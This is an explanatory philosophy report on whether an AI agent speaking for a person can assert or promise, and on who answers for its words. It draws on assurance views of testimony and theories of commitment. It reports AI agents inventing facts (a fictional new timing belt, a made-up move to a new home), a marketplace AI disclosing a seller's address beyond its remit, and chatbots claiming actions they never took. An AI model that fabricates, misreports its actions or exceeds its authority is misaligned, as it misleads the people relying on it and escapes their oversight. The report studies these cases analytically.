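# What is lost when an AI agent speaks in place of a person

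## What is it to speak for someone else?

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task for someone and can communicate with other people or systems as it does so. Businesses use AI agents to answer customers, and private sellers use them to deal with buyers. The person or organisation an agent speaks or acts for is its principal, and the person it speaks to is the listener. Lawyers, press officers and estate agents have long spoken for other people, and fairly settled customs determine who is responsible for what they say. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how far these customs apply when an AI agent speaks instead.

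An invented case shows the difficulty. Ana wants to sell her van for $6,000 and gives the job to an AI agent, typing only "sell the van, be helpful". When Ben writes to ask about the van, the agent replies that the van got a new timing belt in March and promises to hold it for him until Friday. In fact the van still has its old belt, which could snap and wreck the engine, and another buyer takes the van on Thursday. Ana had never mentioned the belt to the agent or offered to hold the van for anyone.

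### A statement and a promise

The sentence about the belt is a statement about how things are, and it was already false when Ben read it. The sentence about Friday is a promise about something still to come, so on Wednesday Ben could not yet have called it broken.

Philosophers class both as speech acts, things that people do by saying something. The general theory comes from J. L. Austin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* explains that he distinguished several levels in a single utterance. Uttering words with a certain meaning is the locutionary act. What the speaker does in uttering them, such as asserting, warning or promising, is the illocutionary act. Affecting the hearer, for example by convincing or frightening them, is the perlocutionary act. Ana's agent produced meaningful English sentences, and they had an effect if Ben stopped looking at other vans. It is less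 clear whether anyone performed an illocutionary act, such as telling Ben something or promising him something, and if so, who. It is natural to say "the agent promised", but that does not settle whether software can promise.

Computer scientists who study software agents have a formula for promises. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) writes a commitment as ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩, where a debtor x owes a creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless a release ρ cancels the debt. In the van example, Ben is the creditor, the action is keeping the van for him, the window closes on Friday, and there is no further condition. It is less clear whether the debtor is the agent or Ana. If it is the agent, the debt may be worth very little, because Ana can hand the keys to someone else, and one agent cannot directly commit another, as Tang and colleagues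 note from earlier work. If it is Ana, something has to tie her to a promise she never saw.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) concludes that standing, not rank, should decide who may release an agent from a promise. By that test, Ben could have given up the hold on the van because he holds the claim, but Ana's authority over the agent would not have entitled her to cancel it. In the paper's simulated workplace, larger models dropped promises when anyone directly told them to.

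### Taking someone's word

The sentence about the belt is a statement, but it also looks like testimony. The term covers far more than evidence in court. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, testimony happens whenever one person tells something to someone else. More fully, it is a statement offered to others as something they may believe on the speaker's word. Most of what anyone knows about history, or about a second-hand van's past, comes from testimony.

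Definitions of testimony differ in ways that matter for Ben. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* reports a proposal by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey to distinguish two kinds. Speaker testimony depends on what the speaker reasonably intends to convey, and hearer testimony on what the hearer reasonably takes an act of communication to convey. The two usually coincide in conversation between two people. They seem to differ here, because Ben reasonably took the message as information about the belt, while Ana intended to convey nothing about belts. Lackey's definition still requires that somebody perform an act of communication, so it isn't enough to establish whether Ben received testimony from anyone.

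A listener who believes what he hears may be right by luck, so philosophers require more than truth before they call a belief knowledge. They call this further requirement warrant, which is whatever makes a belief good enough to count as knowledge if it is true. Much of the philosophy of testimony is an argument about where a listener's warrant comes from.

### Authority, answerability and recourse

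Authority might tie Ana to the agent's sentences. Authority is the range of things that a principal has empowered a proxy, anyone who speaks in another's place, to say or agree to on her behalf. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the legal definition for human proxies, which requires that one person agrees that another shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and that the other consents. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning that the agent must act only for the principal's benefit. The paper points out that software gives no such consent. Ana's AI agent is an agent in the computing sense, and calling it one does not make the legal rules apply.

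Sometimes a proxy plainly oversteps. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent agreed to pay $900. Ana's instruction contains no such figure. It does not rule out discussing belts or holding the van, and a helpful seller might well discuss both, but it also contains no facts about the belt. Ana would probably say that she had allowed the agent to answer questions but not to make up the answers. That distinction is sensible, but Ben could not have drawn it because he never saw the instruction.

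If Ana does say this, she is disavowing the statement, which means refusing to let it bind her. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, a study of spokespeople, says a principal may disavow statements that exceed the spokesperson's authority. He adds that the limits of that authority are often vague, so some cases will have no clear answer.

Ben wants someone answerable, meaning a person from whom he can properly demand reasons, a correction or amends. He also wants recourse, which is what a listener can do when a statement proves false or a promise is broken. He might complain, leave a bad review, ask for compensation or go to court. Answerability and recourse usually occur together, but not always. A seller with no money is fully answerable for her lies but cannot repay anyone. A marketplace that refunds every unhappy buyer without asking questions provides recourse, but nobody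 there has explained why the message mentioned a new belt.

### Four ways words can pass through a machine

People say that a machine "spoke for" someone in several quite different situations. In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Goffman (1981) offers a way to separate them, based on human conversation. He argued that the word "speaker" covers several roles. The animator produces the sounds, the author chooses the sentiments and the wording, and the principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. In ordinary talk, one person does all of this. Someone who reads a deposition aloud, or interprets a speech as it happens, animates someone else's position. In the sense of "principal" introduced above, Ana is her AI agent's principal simply because it acts for her. Goffman's sense is narrower, and she is the principal of the sentence about the belt only if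 it establishes her position and commits her to it.

A machine may only carry a message. Suppose Ana writes "new timing belt in March" and an app reads it aloud to Ben, or translates it into Spanish. Ana has chosen what to say and has said it, and the machine is an animator. If the sentence is false, Ben's complaint is against Ana, just as if she had sent a letter. Human proxies sometimes do little more. Ludwig describes how Barack Obama's spokesman Kevin Lewis delivered a prepared statement denying that the White House had ordered surveillance of any American citizen. The denial was Obama's, because Lewis was repeating a text.

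Drafting is different because the machine supplies the words. If Ana asks for a reply to Ben, reads the suggestion about the belt and presses send, she has adopted a sentence she did not write. Tang and colleagues follow this ordinary view when they count promises. They do not treat text that an agent writes on a user's behalf, such as a drafted email, as a commitment by the agent. Communication researchers treat drafting as part of AI-mediated communication, a field that covers software that alters or generates messages for a communicator. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025) takes from that field a measure called autonomy, the degree to which AI can work on messages without the sender's supervision. Because autonomy varies by degree, drafting has no exact boundary.

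Commercial products are already near that edge. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced automatic replies for sellers on Facebook Marketplace, its classifieds service. When a buyer asks whether an item is available, Meta AI can draft and send a reply based on the listing's description, price and pickup location. Sellers can preview and edit these replies while they create the listing. They therefore approve the wording before any buyer has asked, which is less oversight than reading each message but more than none. According to *Meta AI Shares Seller’s Address* (Kinchlow, 2026), Meta's Muse AI had gone well beyond drafting on the same marketplace by September. It gave out a seller's pickup address and arranged a deal, and the buyer turned up at the seller's home unexpectedly.

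In that case, as in Ana's, the agent has discretion over what it says for a person. The principal sets a goal, and the agent decides during the exchange what to say and how to say it. Human spokespeople do this whenever they take questions. Ludwig compares them to ghostwriters and observes that a principal cannot have intended each sentence, since she could not have foreseen each question. Ordinarily she has at least told the spokesperson what her views are, but Ana had not.

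Agents already trade real goods this way. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 of the company's employees. The company's AI model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell and what they might buy. Agents built on Claude then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without going back to the employees for approval. In the version of the market whose deals were honored, they struck 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them. Participants were broadly satisfied. But one agent, while arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, wrote that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic treats such details as inventions and suspects that the model was playing the part of a human online. This one was unlikely to lose anyone money, but the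 new timing belt is the same sort of invention, and a buyer would rely on it. Anthropic says it does not think agents should run without human approval in the real world.

Finally, a general chatbot may speak to its own user. Ben might ask one how long timing belts last before he writes to Ana. The chatbot doesn't answer on behalf of a seller, and the company that built it has taken no position on Ben's question. It is hard to say who the principal is, if there is one. Such chatbots also make promises. Tang and colleagues tested replies to requests like "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning" from models that had no tools and no information about whether they would run again. Four small models with publicly available weights promised something impossible, or reported an action they had not taken, in 45.9% of replies. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%. A user who misses the rent after such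 a promise has no clear principal to turn to, as Ben would have in Ana. A customer-service chatbot may look the same on the screen, but it belongs in the same category as Ana's agent because it speaks for the business that put it there.

Most of what follows concerns agents that speak for a principal and have some discretion over what they say. The report also covers general chatbots because much of the philosophy of AI and testimony is about them, and its conclusions may not hold when an AI speaks for a person.

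### What Ben may have lost

Would Ben have been better off if Ana had answered his messages herself instead of having an agent do it? One way to interpret this question is to ask whether Ben knows less when the agent answers.

The case as it stands cannot test this, because the statement about the belt is false and nobody can come to know a falsehood. We can change the facts so that the van did get a new belt in March and the agent found the garage's invoice in Ana's email before it replied. A pair of examples by the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why the invoice matters. Wilma has long known Fred to be reliable. He tells her that Barney has been at a stonecutters' conference all day, and she believes him. In one version Fred knows this, and in the other he makes it up and it happens to be true. Wilma seems to have knowledge only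 when Fred does, although her own situation is the same in both versions.

If an agent made up the claim about a new belt and happened to be right, Ben would be in the same position as the unlucky Wilma. The same would be true if a human seller did this. A fair comparison is therefore between an agent that works from the invoice and an equally reliable Ana who remembers paying the garage. If Ben still knows less when he hears it from the agent, accuracy cannot be the reason. The reason might be the lack of assurance, a speaker's act of taking responsibility, towards a particular listener, for the truth of what she says. On the assurance view, this act gives the listener a different kind of reason to believe her than evidence does. If that view is wrong, it is much harder to see what knowledge Ben could be missing.

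The question can also be about standing, meaning whether Ben has lost someone to hold to account. In the original case, the belt is old, the van has gone, and Ben wants an explanation and perhaps some money. If Ana had written the messages, he could have demanded both from her. Because the agent wrote them, she can reply that she never said any of it, and a demand to the agent may produce only a fluent apology. This possible loss does not depend on the assurance view. Someone who thinks a seller's word is only evidence, like a fuel gauge reading, can still think that a seller who misleads a buyer owes him something.

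Either loss can occur without the other. If Ben finds the garage's invoice himself, he may know that the belt is new even though nobody has given him their word about it. If Ana lies to him in person, he learns nothing about the belt, but he knows whom to blame.

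## Does being told something give more than evidence?

Suppose the van did get its new belt, and Ana, who remembers paying for it, tells Ben so herself. If he believes her, most people would say he now knows the belt is new. Some philosophers think her message is evidence like any other, such as a video of the mechanic fitting the belt. Others think that Ana, by giving her word, gives Ben something he couldn't get from any video.

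### Evidence and reliability

On the older view, Ana's message is evidence. Ben reads it, remembers that people usually get such details right about their own vans, and infers that the belt is probably new. Philosophers call this view reductionism, because it reduces learning from testimony to perception, memory and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it back at least to David Hume. In its standard form, a listener needs positive reasons to think the testimony is reliable, which must not rest on other testimony, and must have no unanswered grounds for doubt.

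Global reductionists look for reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. It is hard to see how anyone could collect them, since nobody has checked more than a small fraction of what they have been told about history or medicine, and checking Alice's word usually means relying on Bill's. Local reductionists ask only for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. Ben might have some if he has dealt with Ana before. But a traveller who knows almost nothing about the stranger she asks for directions to her hotel also seems to have warrant for believing the answer.

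Non-reductionists, who draw on Thomas Reid, avoid this difficulty by holding that listeners have a right to believe what people tell them unless they have reason to doubt it. Their critics think this permits gullibility. In Jennifer Lackey's example, aliens drop a notebook that seems to be in English and to report that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, but believing it would be irrational.

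Reliabilists think a belief has warrant if the processes behind it tend to produce true beliefs. When Ben believes Ana, those processes are the one that leads her to say what she says and the one by which he notices, or fails to notice, signs that something is wrong. On this view, Ben can have warrant without being able to explain why Ana is reliable. That fits the earlier example of Wilma, whose knowledge seems to depend on Fred's. But the view has an awkward result when a driver hears Rebecca report heavy traffic on one motorway and Umar report that another is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar is not, but the driver has no reason to prefer either. Many reliabilists have to say that the driver has warrant for believing Rebecca and none for believing Umar.

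On both reductionist and reliabilist views, Ana's responsibility for her words matters to Ben's knowledge only if it makes those words more likely to be true.

### The assurance view

Defenders of the assurance view think this leaves out the responsibility Ana took on when she told Ben about the belt. Angus Ross gave an early version of the view in 1986. In passages quoted in *Retraction and Testimonial Justification*, Ross says the speaker's responsibility for the belief's truth gives the listener something like a "moral entitlement" to hold it. He held that this entitlement is sometimes enough for knowledge, because nobody can accuse the listener of carelessness for believing what the speaker said.

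In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran (2005) took up Ross's idea and argued that a speaker's word is an essentially different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. He expanded the argument in his 2018 book, *The Exchange of Words*. Reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Peter J. Graham reconstructs Moran's account of telling from three intentions. The speaker intends to give the listener a distinctive kind of reason to believe something. She also intends him to recognise that she is openly and freely taking responsibility for the truth of his belief, which includes giving him a right to complain if she cannot back it up. Finally, she intends this recognition to be part of what gives him the reason. The listener must also understand what she is doing. If Ben takes Ana's message for spam and never realises that she is addressing him, she has only tried to tell him.

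Moran's argument that this reason is not evidence runs roughly as follows.

1. A piece of evidence supports a conclusion whatever anyone intends. A fingerprint at the ice cream shop shows that someone was there, whether or not she meant to leave it.
2. When we learn that someone planted a piece of evidence to make us believe something, we normally trust it less. A cigarette butt in an ashtray is a clue until the detective finds out that somebody put it there for him to find. Then it looks like "tainted evidence".
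3. Speakers choose their words, and listeners know this. If words were only evidence of what speakers believe, listeners should treat all of them as tainted. They would do better to read speakers' minds directly and ignore what they say.
4. Listeners do nothing of the kind. They value a statement because the speaker chose to make it. "Only as a free declaration does it have that value for me," Moran writes, in a passage that Lawlor (2019), in *Telling as Joint Action*, quotes.
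5. So a speaker's assurance counts in favour of a belief only because she freely gives it, while evidence counts regardless. They are different kinds of reason.

Graham argues against the claim about planted evidence. The cigarette butt looks like bad evidence because the story suggests a frame-up, but people also leave evidence on purpose to help others find the truth. He imagines a theist who believes that God produced all the evidence for the laws of nature so that humans could read his thoughts. It would be odd for her to conclude that God was a fraud. If deliberate evidence can be good evidence, Ana's message may be good evidence too. Graham also doubts that mind-reading is a fair comparison, because for very many beliefs, asking is the only practical way to find out what a person thinks.

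I think these objections succeed against the third step, but an assurance, unlike a fingerprint, still depends on someone's choosing to give it. The remaining disagreement is partly about words. Graham notes that many philosophers use "reason" and "evidence" interchangeably, and for them an assurance is an unusual kind of evidence. *Retraction and Testimonial Justification* also calls Moran's use of "evidence" idiosyncratic, but finds a substantive thesis behind it. On that reading, if Ana is knowledgeable and sincere, her responsibility for Ben's belief is itself his warrant, rather than a fact from which he works out how likely a new belt is.

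### Telling someone in particular

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes telling as an invitation. On his analysis, a speaker tells a listener something just when the listener recognises a particular intention behind the speaker's assertion. The speaker intends the listener to gain access to a provisional entitlement to believe the claim by recognising that very intention. The entitlement is provisional because other things the listener knows may override it.

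An invitation to trust can fail in more than one way. If Ben does not grasp what Ana is doing, she has told him nothing. If he grasps it but does not trust her, she has told him, but he has turned down the entitlement available to him, which he can acquire only by trusting her. Hinchman thinks this explains why a speaker can feel slighted. Suppose a woman sees that a man needs to know the time and tells him it is noon, and he acts as if her words gave him no reason to think so. Unless he doubts her watch, she can properly take this as a refusal to trust her. Someone who overhears her and pays no attention does not slight her, because she never invited him to trust her.

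Speakers sometimes deliberately avoid telling people things. In another of Hinchman's examples, Stephen thinks that Anna was cruel to her mother, but he knows that they will have a row if he says so. Instead he muses, as if to himself, that some of those remarks did seem a bit cruel. He hopes that Anna will come to believe it, but he avoids giving her the special right to challenge him that she would have if he told her. Hinchman argues that musing instead of telling would make no sense if telling only supplied evidence, since Anna learns what Stephen thinks either way. The example does show that telling has a downside for Stephen, but it is less clear that telling would give Anna any better grounds for her belief.

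Benjamin McMyler put the relationship between speaker and listener at the centre of the theory. Nickel explains in *Assurance views of testimony* that McMyler drew on Stephen Darwall's idea of a second-personal reason, which one person gives another and which has force only if the recipient recognises the giver's authority to give it. On this view, only Ben can accept Ana's assurance in the way she offered it, though anyone else who sees the message can treat it as evidence about the belt.

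### Passing the buck

Suppose Ben's sister asks how he can be so sure about the belt. He can answer that Ana told him, and send his sister to her, without taking the engine apart. Philosophers call it passing the buck when someone meets a challenge to a belief by referring the challenger to the person who told them. If Ana only heard it from the garage, she can pass the buck in turn.

McMyler thinks only the assurance view can explain why Ben may hand a challenge to his belief over to Ana. If Ana's message were evidence, Ben would have been responsible for gathering and weighing it, and so for defending the conclusion he drew. On the assurance view, Ana took on the job of defending the belief when she told him.

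Nickel (2013), in *Testimonial entitlement, norms of assertion, and privacy*, sets out Sanford Goldberg's simpler explanation. People who testify make assertions, and the norm is to assert only what one knows, or at least has adequate support for. Because everyone knows this norm exists, listeners may hold speakers to it, for example by passing the buck to them or blaming them for a falsehood. Robert Brandom's view that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it leads to much the same conclusion. Neither explanation needs a special kind of reason for belief.

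McMyler's conclusion also doesn't follow from the practice. If Ana had made up the new belt, Ben could still send his sister to her, but his belief would be worthless. Passing the buck shows that someone is answerable for what Ben believes, but not that he has good grounds for it.

Assurance theorists often compare assurances with promises to support their view. A promise gives the person who accepts it a right to rely on the promised action, so perhaps an assurance gives its recipient a right to believe what is said. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, finds three ways the comparison fails. First, a promise must be accepted. If a man offers to weed his neighbour's garden and she just shrugs, she cannot complain later about the weeds. An assurance needs only to be heard and understood. Second, a careless promise still binds, but Moran himself concedes that a careless assurance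 gives the listener no good reason to believe it. Third, a half-hearted promise binds as firmly as an emphatic one, whereas a half-hearted assurance gives a weaker reason for belief.

The point about carelessness matters most for Ben. If Ana promises to hold the van until Friday, she owes it to him to do so, even if she promised thoughtlessly. But thoughtlessly assuring him that the belt is new doesn't make it new, though she may owe him an apology.

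### The eavesdropper

Lackey's best-known objection to the assurance view involves an eavesdropper. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open while Evelyn secretly listens in. You and Evelyn are equally good at judging testimony, know the same things about your friend, and have no reason to doubt her. Your friend has assured only you, yet it is hard to see how your belief is better supported than Evelyn's. If it is not, the assurance seems to have added nothing to your knowledge.

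Some defenders reply that Evelyn has drawn a conclusion from something she overheard, while you have accepted your friend's word, so the two beliefs might have different but equally good kinds of warrant. *Retraction and Testimonial Justification* grants that assurance theorists could exclude eavesdroppers on these grounds and still have a theory of ordinary telling. But if Evelyn can know just as much by treating the words as evidence, then so could you, and losing the assurance would not necessarily mean losing the knowledge.

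Unlike McMyler and Hinchman, Moran holds that Evelyn gets the same reason to believe as you do, though only you get the right to complain, according to Graham's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Graham compares this to speed limits. Only the police can enforce them, but other drivers can also count on most people not to go much too fast, because those people know the police are there. Similarly, Evelyn can reason that your friend would hardly have risked your complaints without good grounds for what she said. This explains Evelyn's knowledge very well, but it also makes the right to complain look a lot like evidence.

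*Retraction and Testimonial Justification* tries to separate warrant from responsibility more cleanly, using a case in which nobody is responsible any longer. Speakers can take back what they have said without calling it false or explaining the withdrawal, and listeners can then no longer hold them to it. If a listener's warrant consisted in the speaker's responsibility, it should disappear when the speaker retracts. A defender of that view might answer that an unexplained withdrawal is itself a reason for doubt, and often it is. But suppose Ana writes to Ben, "I take back what I said about the belt", and Ben knows that her solicitor has told her to put nothing about the van's condition in writing. She no longer stands behind the statement, but he has as much reason as before to think it true.

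### Children

Nick Leonard objects that the assurance view asks too much of listeners. To satisfy Hinchman's conditions, a listener has to recognise that the speaker intends him to gain a reason by recognising that she intends him to gain it. That is a thought about the speaker's thoughts about his own thoughts. Three-year-olds plainly learn from what their parents tell them, but developmental psychologists find that children do not usually manage such thoughts until they are five or six. Leonard raises a similar problem about autistic people.

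Reductionists face a version of the same problem, since a three-year-old has had little chance to check her parents' record. But Schmitt thinks it is especially damaging for assurance theorists. They reject reductionism partly because it makes learning from testimony too hard, so their own theory should work for listeners who have few other reasons to believe a speaker, and he argues that it does not.

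One reply is to make telling less demanding. Lawlor suggests treating it as something that speaker and listener do together. Children take part in joint activities well before they can form complicated intentions about each other's intentions, and on some accounts a joint action needs only shared goals and expectations. Nickel, discussing trust, mentions another possible reply, a double standard under which small children may rely on their parents without grasping any reason to, while adults in professional life may need one. Both replies allow children to gain knowledge from being told things, but they do so by loosening the conditions that were meant to explain how assurance produces warrant.

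### The case of Diederik Stapel

The most serious objection is that giving an assurance does not make a statement likely to be true. Liars give assurances, and so do honest people who are wrong. Joseph Shieber describes this as a failure to meet a basic aim of any theory of knowledge, that people believe only what is likely to be true. Nickel thinks Shieber's version is too strict, because the surest way to avoid false beliefs from testimony would be to believe nobody. But he accepts a milder version, that a theory should not approve of unreliable ways of forming beliefs.

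Nickel's example is Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and dean whose work was found in 2011 to rest largely on fraudulent data. Colleagues and doctoral students who had no part in the fraud believed much of what he told them without making the checks that would have exposed it. They had respectable reasons to trust him, since he had long experience, journals had vetted his papers, and he had a reputation to lose. Nickel argues that assurance theorists seem bound to approve of how these colleagues formed their beliefs. He would prefer a view that requires scientists to do a good deal of independent checking, even though it gives assurance a much smaller role.

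Schmitt reconstructs Moran's reply as a two-stage theory. A speaker's assurance is enough to give the listener a reason, but whether that reason is good depends on background conditions. Moran says it depends "both on his sincerity and on his having discharged his epistemic responsibilities". On this theory, Stapel's colleagues had a reason to believe him, but a bad one. Moran insists that the background conditions are still not enough without the assurance. Until we know that someone is telling us something, and not practising a speech, for example, there is nothing for his sincerity or expertise to support.

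That is a fair point about what makes words worth assessing, but whether the listener knows anything still depends on the background conditions, which are the same conditions reliabilists care about. Schmitt adds that another speech act, such as plain assertion, might make those conditions relevant equally well.

Hinchman gives assurance a larger role. In his later work, as Nickel describes it, a speaker who gives an assurance undertakes to meet the listener's needs as well as to report her own opinion. Nickel illustrates this with Henrik, who wonders whether the leftovers in the fridge are safe, and Serena, who looks at them and thinks they are. A device that read this belief directly from her brain might not help Henrik much, because he may have had food poisoning recently and want a higher standard of safety than she applies to herself. If Serena properly assures him that the food is fine,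 she takes his standard into account. She might even assure him of something she does not quite believe, because she can see that it meets his standard though not her own.

This is the best account of what a listener gains from an assurance beyond a report of the speaker's belief. If Ben mentions that he plans to drive the van across a desert, a considerate Ana will check the invoice before she repeats that the belt is new. But Ben gains only if Ana does adjust what she tells him, and an evidentialist can count that as evidence too, because a speaker who allows for Ben's needs is a more reliable source for him. Stapel, by contrast, would have said the right things to his colleagues whatever their needs were.

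Faulkner's *The presumption of assurance* (2021) starts from the same difficulty, that speakers lie and overreach, and concludes that we have reason to believe what we are told once we recognise that tellings are trusted. He adds that trust gives reasons in the same way when a belief rests on evidence, which makes the contrast between assurance and evidence less sharp than it was for Moran.

### Taking care because someone may complain

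Nickel takes a position between the two camps, as do Faulkner and Goldberg on his reading. On this view, speakers answer for their words, as assurance theorists hold, and this explains why those words are likely to be true. Ana knows that Ben may come back to her if the belt turns out to be old. She wants to avoid that, so she takes care to say only what she has good grounds for. This makes her more reliable, and Ben can work that out, which gives him an additional reason to believe her. Nickel calls the speaker's part in this "dependence-responsiveness".

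Nickel also sets out when a listener can rely on this kind of reason. The listener must reasonably believe that a norm of assertion applies, that the speaker is likely to respond to it, that she has asserted the claim, and that she is in a position to know whether it is true. He must also have no further grounds for doubt. Even then, Nickel thinks the norm seldom settles the matter by itself, though it can be decisive when the listener's other evidence leaves the question open.

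These conditions don't restrict the reason to the person addressed. Nickel imagines Al telling Cindy that there is gasoline in the lawnmower while Bill stands nearby. Bill can reason that Al is the kind of person who respects the norm, even though Al was talking to Cindy. This explains Evelyn's knowledge. The warrant also remains if Ana later withdraws her statement on a lawyer's advice, because it rests on the care she took when she made the statement.

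The argument fails when people do not behave as expected. Stapel invented data even though he had more to lose from exposure than most people ever will, and someone selling a van under a false name has very little to lose. Accountability may well make speakers more careful on the whole, but we cannot tell from the argument by how much, and a listener who relies on it needs some reason to think that this speaker expects to be caught and would mind.

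Even if everyone who hears an assurance can gain the same knowledge from it, only the person addressed might be entitled to complain if it is wrong. In *Assertion and Assurance*, Turri (2014) used ordinary people's judgments to test Lawlor's claim that someone who gives an assurance is accountable to everyone who hears it, including eavesdroppers. He gave 83 people, recruited online, one of two stories each. In both, Sally tells Jeff in private that NanoGenes, a biotechnology firm, is the best investment, and adds "I assure you", while Penelope eavesdrops from the next room. In one story Jeff invests and loses all the money he put in, and in the other Penelope does. Participants then rated whether the investor could blame Sally for being wrong, on a six-point scale from "definitely cannot" (−3) to "definitely can" (3).

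| | Jeff, whom Sally assured | Penelope, who eavesdropped |
|---|---|---|
| Share who thought the investor could blame Sally | 60% | 15% |
| Average rating | 0.05 | −1.73 |

The large gap counts against Lawlor's claim. But the average for Jeff is almost exactly in the middle of the scale, so even a direct assurance did not persuade people that Sally was clearly to blame for a bad tip. The experiment also bears only indirectly on passing the buck, because it measured blame rather than who may demand that Sally justify herself.

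Turri's stories also do not show that the difference comes from the assurance. Nickel thinks that privacy norms can explain why eavesdroppers have so few rights. People who were never meant to hear a conversation are not entitled to ask questions about it, however good their grounds for believing what they heard. Penelope was eavesdropping and had also received no assurance, so either fact could explain the difference. A third story in which she sits openly at the same table while Sally advises Jeff might separate the two explanations.

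Another of Turri's experiments bears on whether ordinary statements count as assurances. Graham had objected that Moran describes one way of telling people things and treats it as the standard one. Turri gave 80 people a story in which Jeff says that he and Sally will arrive by five o'clock, with or without the words "I assure you". Asked to choose between "told" and "assured", 93% of those who read the version with these words chose "assured", as did half of those who read the version without them. So people sometimes hear an ordinary statement as an assurance.

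### A source that is always right and never answers

Ben might instead learn about the belt from a dashboard display that reports the condition of every part of the van and is never wrong. Nobody vouches for its reports, and it cannot explain or defend them. The example is useful because it separates reliability from answerability. Whether an AI system could do more than this display is a separate question.

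For a reductionist, whether Ben has good reason to believe the report depends on what he knows about the display. If he has seen it be right many times, he has excellent evidence that the belt is new, and Ana's word would hardly be better. But its perfect accuracy doesn't help him if he has never come across such a display before, because he has no reason to think it is accurate. A reliabilist requires less of Ben. Because the process behind the report is perfectly reliable, he can know that the belt is new without knowing why the display is right, at least if he is also reasonably alert to signs of error.

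On the middle position, the fear of complaints is useful because it makes speakers careful. The display is already as accurate as the most careful speaker could be, and its accuracy does not depend on that fear. Ben only needs a different reason to expect it to be right. He could assume that Ana would not want him to come back and complain, but to trust the display he needs a track record or some understanding of how it works.

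Only the assurance view implies that Ben's warrant still lacks something when he has all of that. Nobody has freely taken responsibility for his belief, so he lacks the kind of reason that Ana's word would have given him. He may still know. Moran allows that we may learn something even from words that someone utters because their brain is being electrically stimulated, though we would learn it as we learn from a thermometer. Ben can use the display in that way too, but if his sister challenges him, he will have to defend its accuracy himself because he can't refer her to anyone else.

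The missing reason would matter most when Ben had little else to go on. A traveller can take a stranger's word for the way to her hotel, and if assurance theorists are right, that word itself gives her much of her reason to believe the directions. If a strange machine gave the same directions, she would have only her evidence about machines of that sort. Hinchman would add that the display takes no account of what Ben needs. It reports that the belt is new by whatever standard it uses, without adjusting for the desert he is about to cross.

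A source that is never wrong gives no one cause to complain about a falsehood, but real sources are sometimes wrong. When one is, a listener who relied on it is in much the same position as Penelope. He may have had good grounds for his belief, but nobody had given him their word.

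## What does a speaker owe the person addressed?

When Ana gives Ben her word, she takes on obligations to him that a dashboard display could not. Suppose she wrote both of the original messages herself, making a false statement about the belt in one and a promise to hold the van until Friday in the other, and then broke the promise. Ben has a grievance about each, but the statement and the promise commit her to different things.

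### Grounds, sincerity and correction

Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, works out a speaker's obligations from an example. An organiser has hired a coach to take people to an anti-war demonstration on Saturday, and she asks a man whether to keep a seat for him. He hasn't decided, because Saturday's newspapers might change his mind about the war, but he predicts that he will come and tells her she can rely on that. Owens thinks he now has at least three obligations, though he doesn't have to go on the march. He must not be misleading her on purpose, perhaps to get rid of her. His prediction must be reasonable, so he can't ignore his embarrassing habit of dropping politics when someone offers him a more amusing Saturday. And if the newspapers convince him that the war is justified, he must warn her in time to fill the seat.

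Owens holds that people take on the same obligations whenever they give testimony about something important to the listener. So Ana had to be sincere about the belt and have adequate grounds for what she said, and if she later found out that the belt was old, she had to tell Ben. She might meet some of these obligations and not others. If the garage charged her for a belt it never fitted, Ben can't accuse her of lying or carelessness, but she still has to correct the mistake once she discovers it. If she guessed correctly, she was careless even though Ben lost nothing.

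A speaker who fails in these obligations may have to compensate the listener. Owens thinks the compensation should put the listener where he would have been without the false expectation, but need not give him what he expected. Suppose Ben spent $80 on a train to see a van he would have ignored if he had known about the belt. By this measure, Ana owes him $80, not the price of a new belt.

Speakers can take on these obligations without meaning to. Owens imagines someone who makes wild claims to an openly sceptical audience. He is confident that nobody will believe him, but he should have realised that more credulous people could overhear. If they rely on what he said, he has wronged them. A speaker also cannot make a statement while refusing responsibility for it. If someone says "I'll be at the demo, but don't take my word for it", people are puzzled unless they understand the second part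 as partly withdrawing the first.

### Answering a challenge

Suppose Ben's mechanic looks at Ana's photographs and says the belt must be years old. Ana now has to do something about her statement. Philosophers have explained why in different ways, and *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* (Shapiro, 2018) compares their explanations.

C. S. Peirce modelled assertion on the affidavit. Someone who swears an affidavit becomes liable to a penalty if what she says is untrue and she has no sufficient excuse. Peirce thought every assertion works this way, though the penalty is usually just some loss of the speaker's reputation for truthfulness. His account explains why Ben may blame Ana and trust her less in future. Shapiro objects that it doesn't explain why she should have to give reasons. A detective who says he will eat his hat if Smith is innocent has accepted a penalty for being wrong, but if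 someone asks for his evidence, he can apparently answer, "Just wait and you'll see."

Robert Brandom makes the giving of reasons part of what asserting is. On his account, a speaker who asserts something undertakes a commitment to justify it and also licenses other people to assert it on her authority. In Shapiro's formulation, asserting a claim has two effects, which last until the speaker retracts it:

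1. The speaker must respond to appropriate challenges by citing support for the claim, by neutralising the challenge, or by retracting.
2. Anyone who learns of the assertion may repeat the claim and, if someone challenges him, pass the buck to the original speaker, unless something defeats this right.

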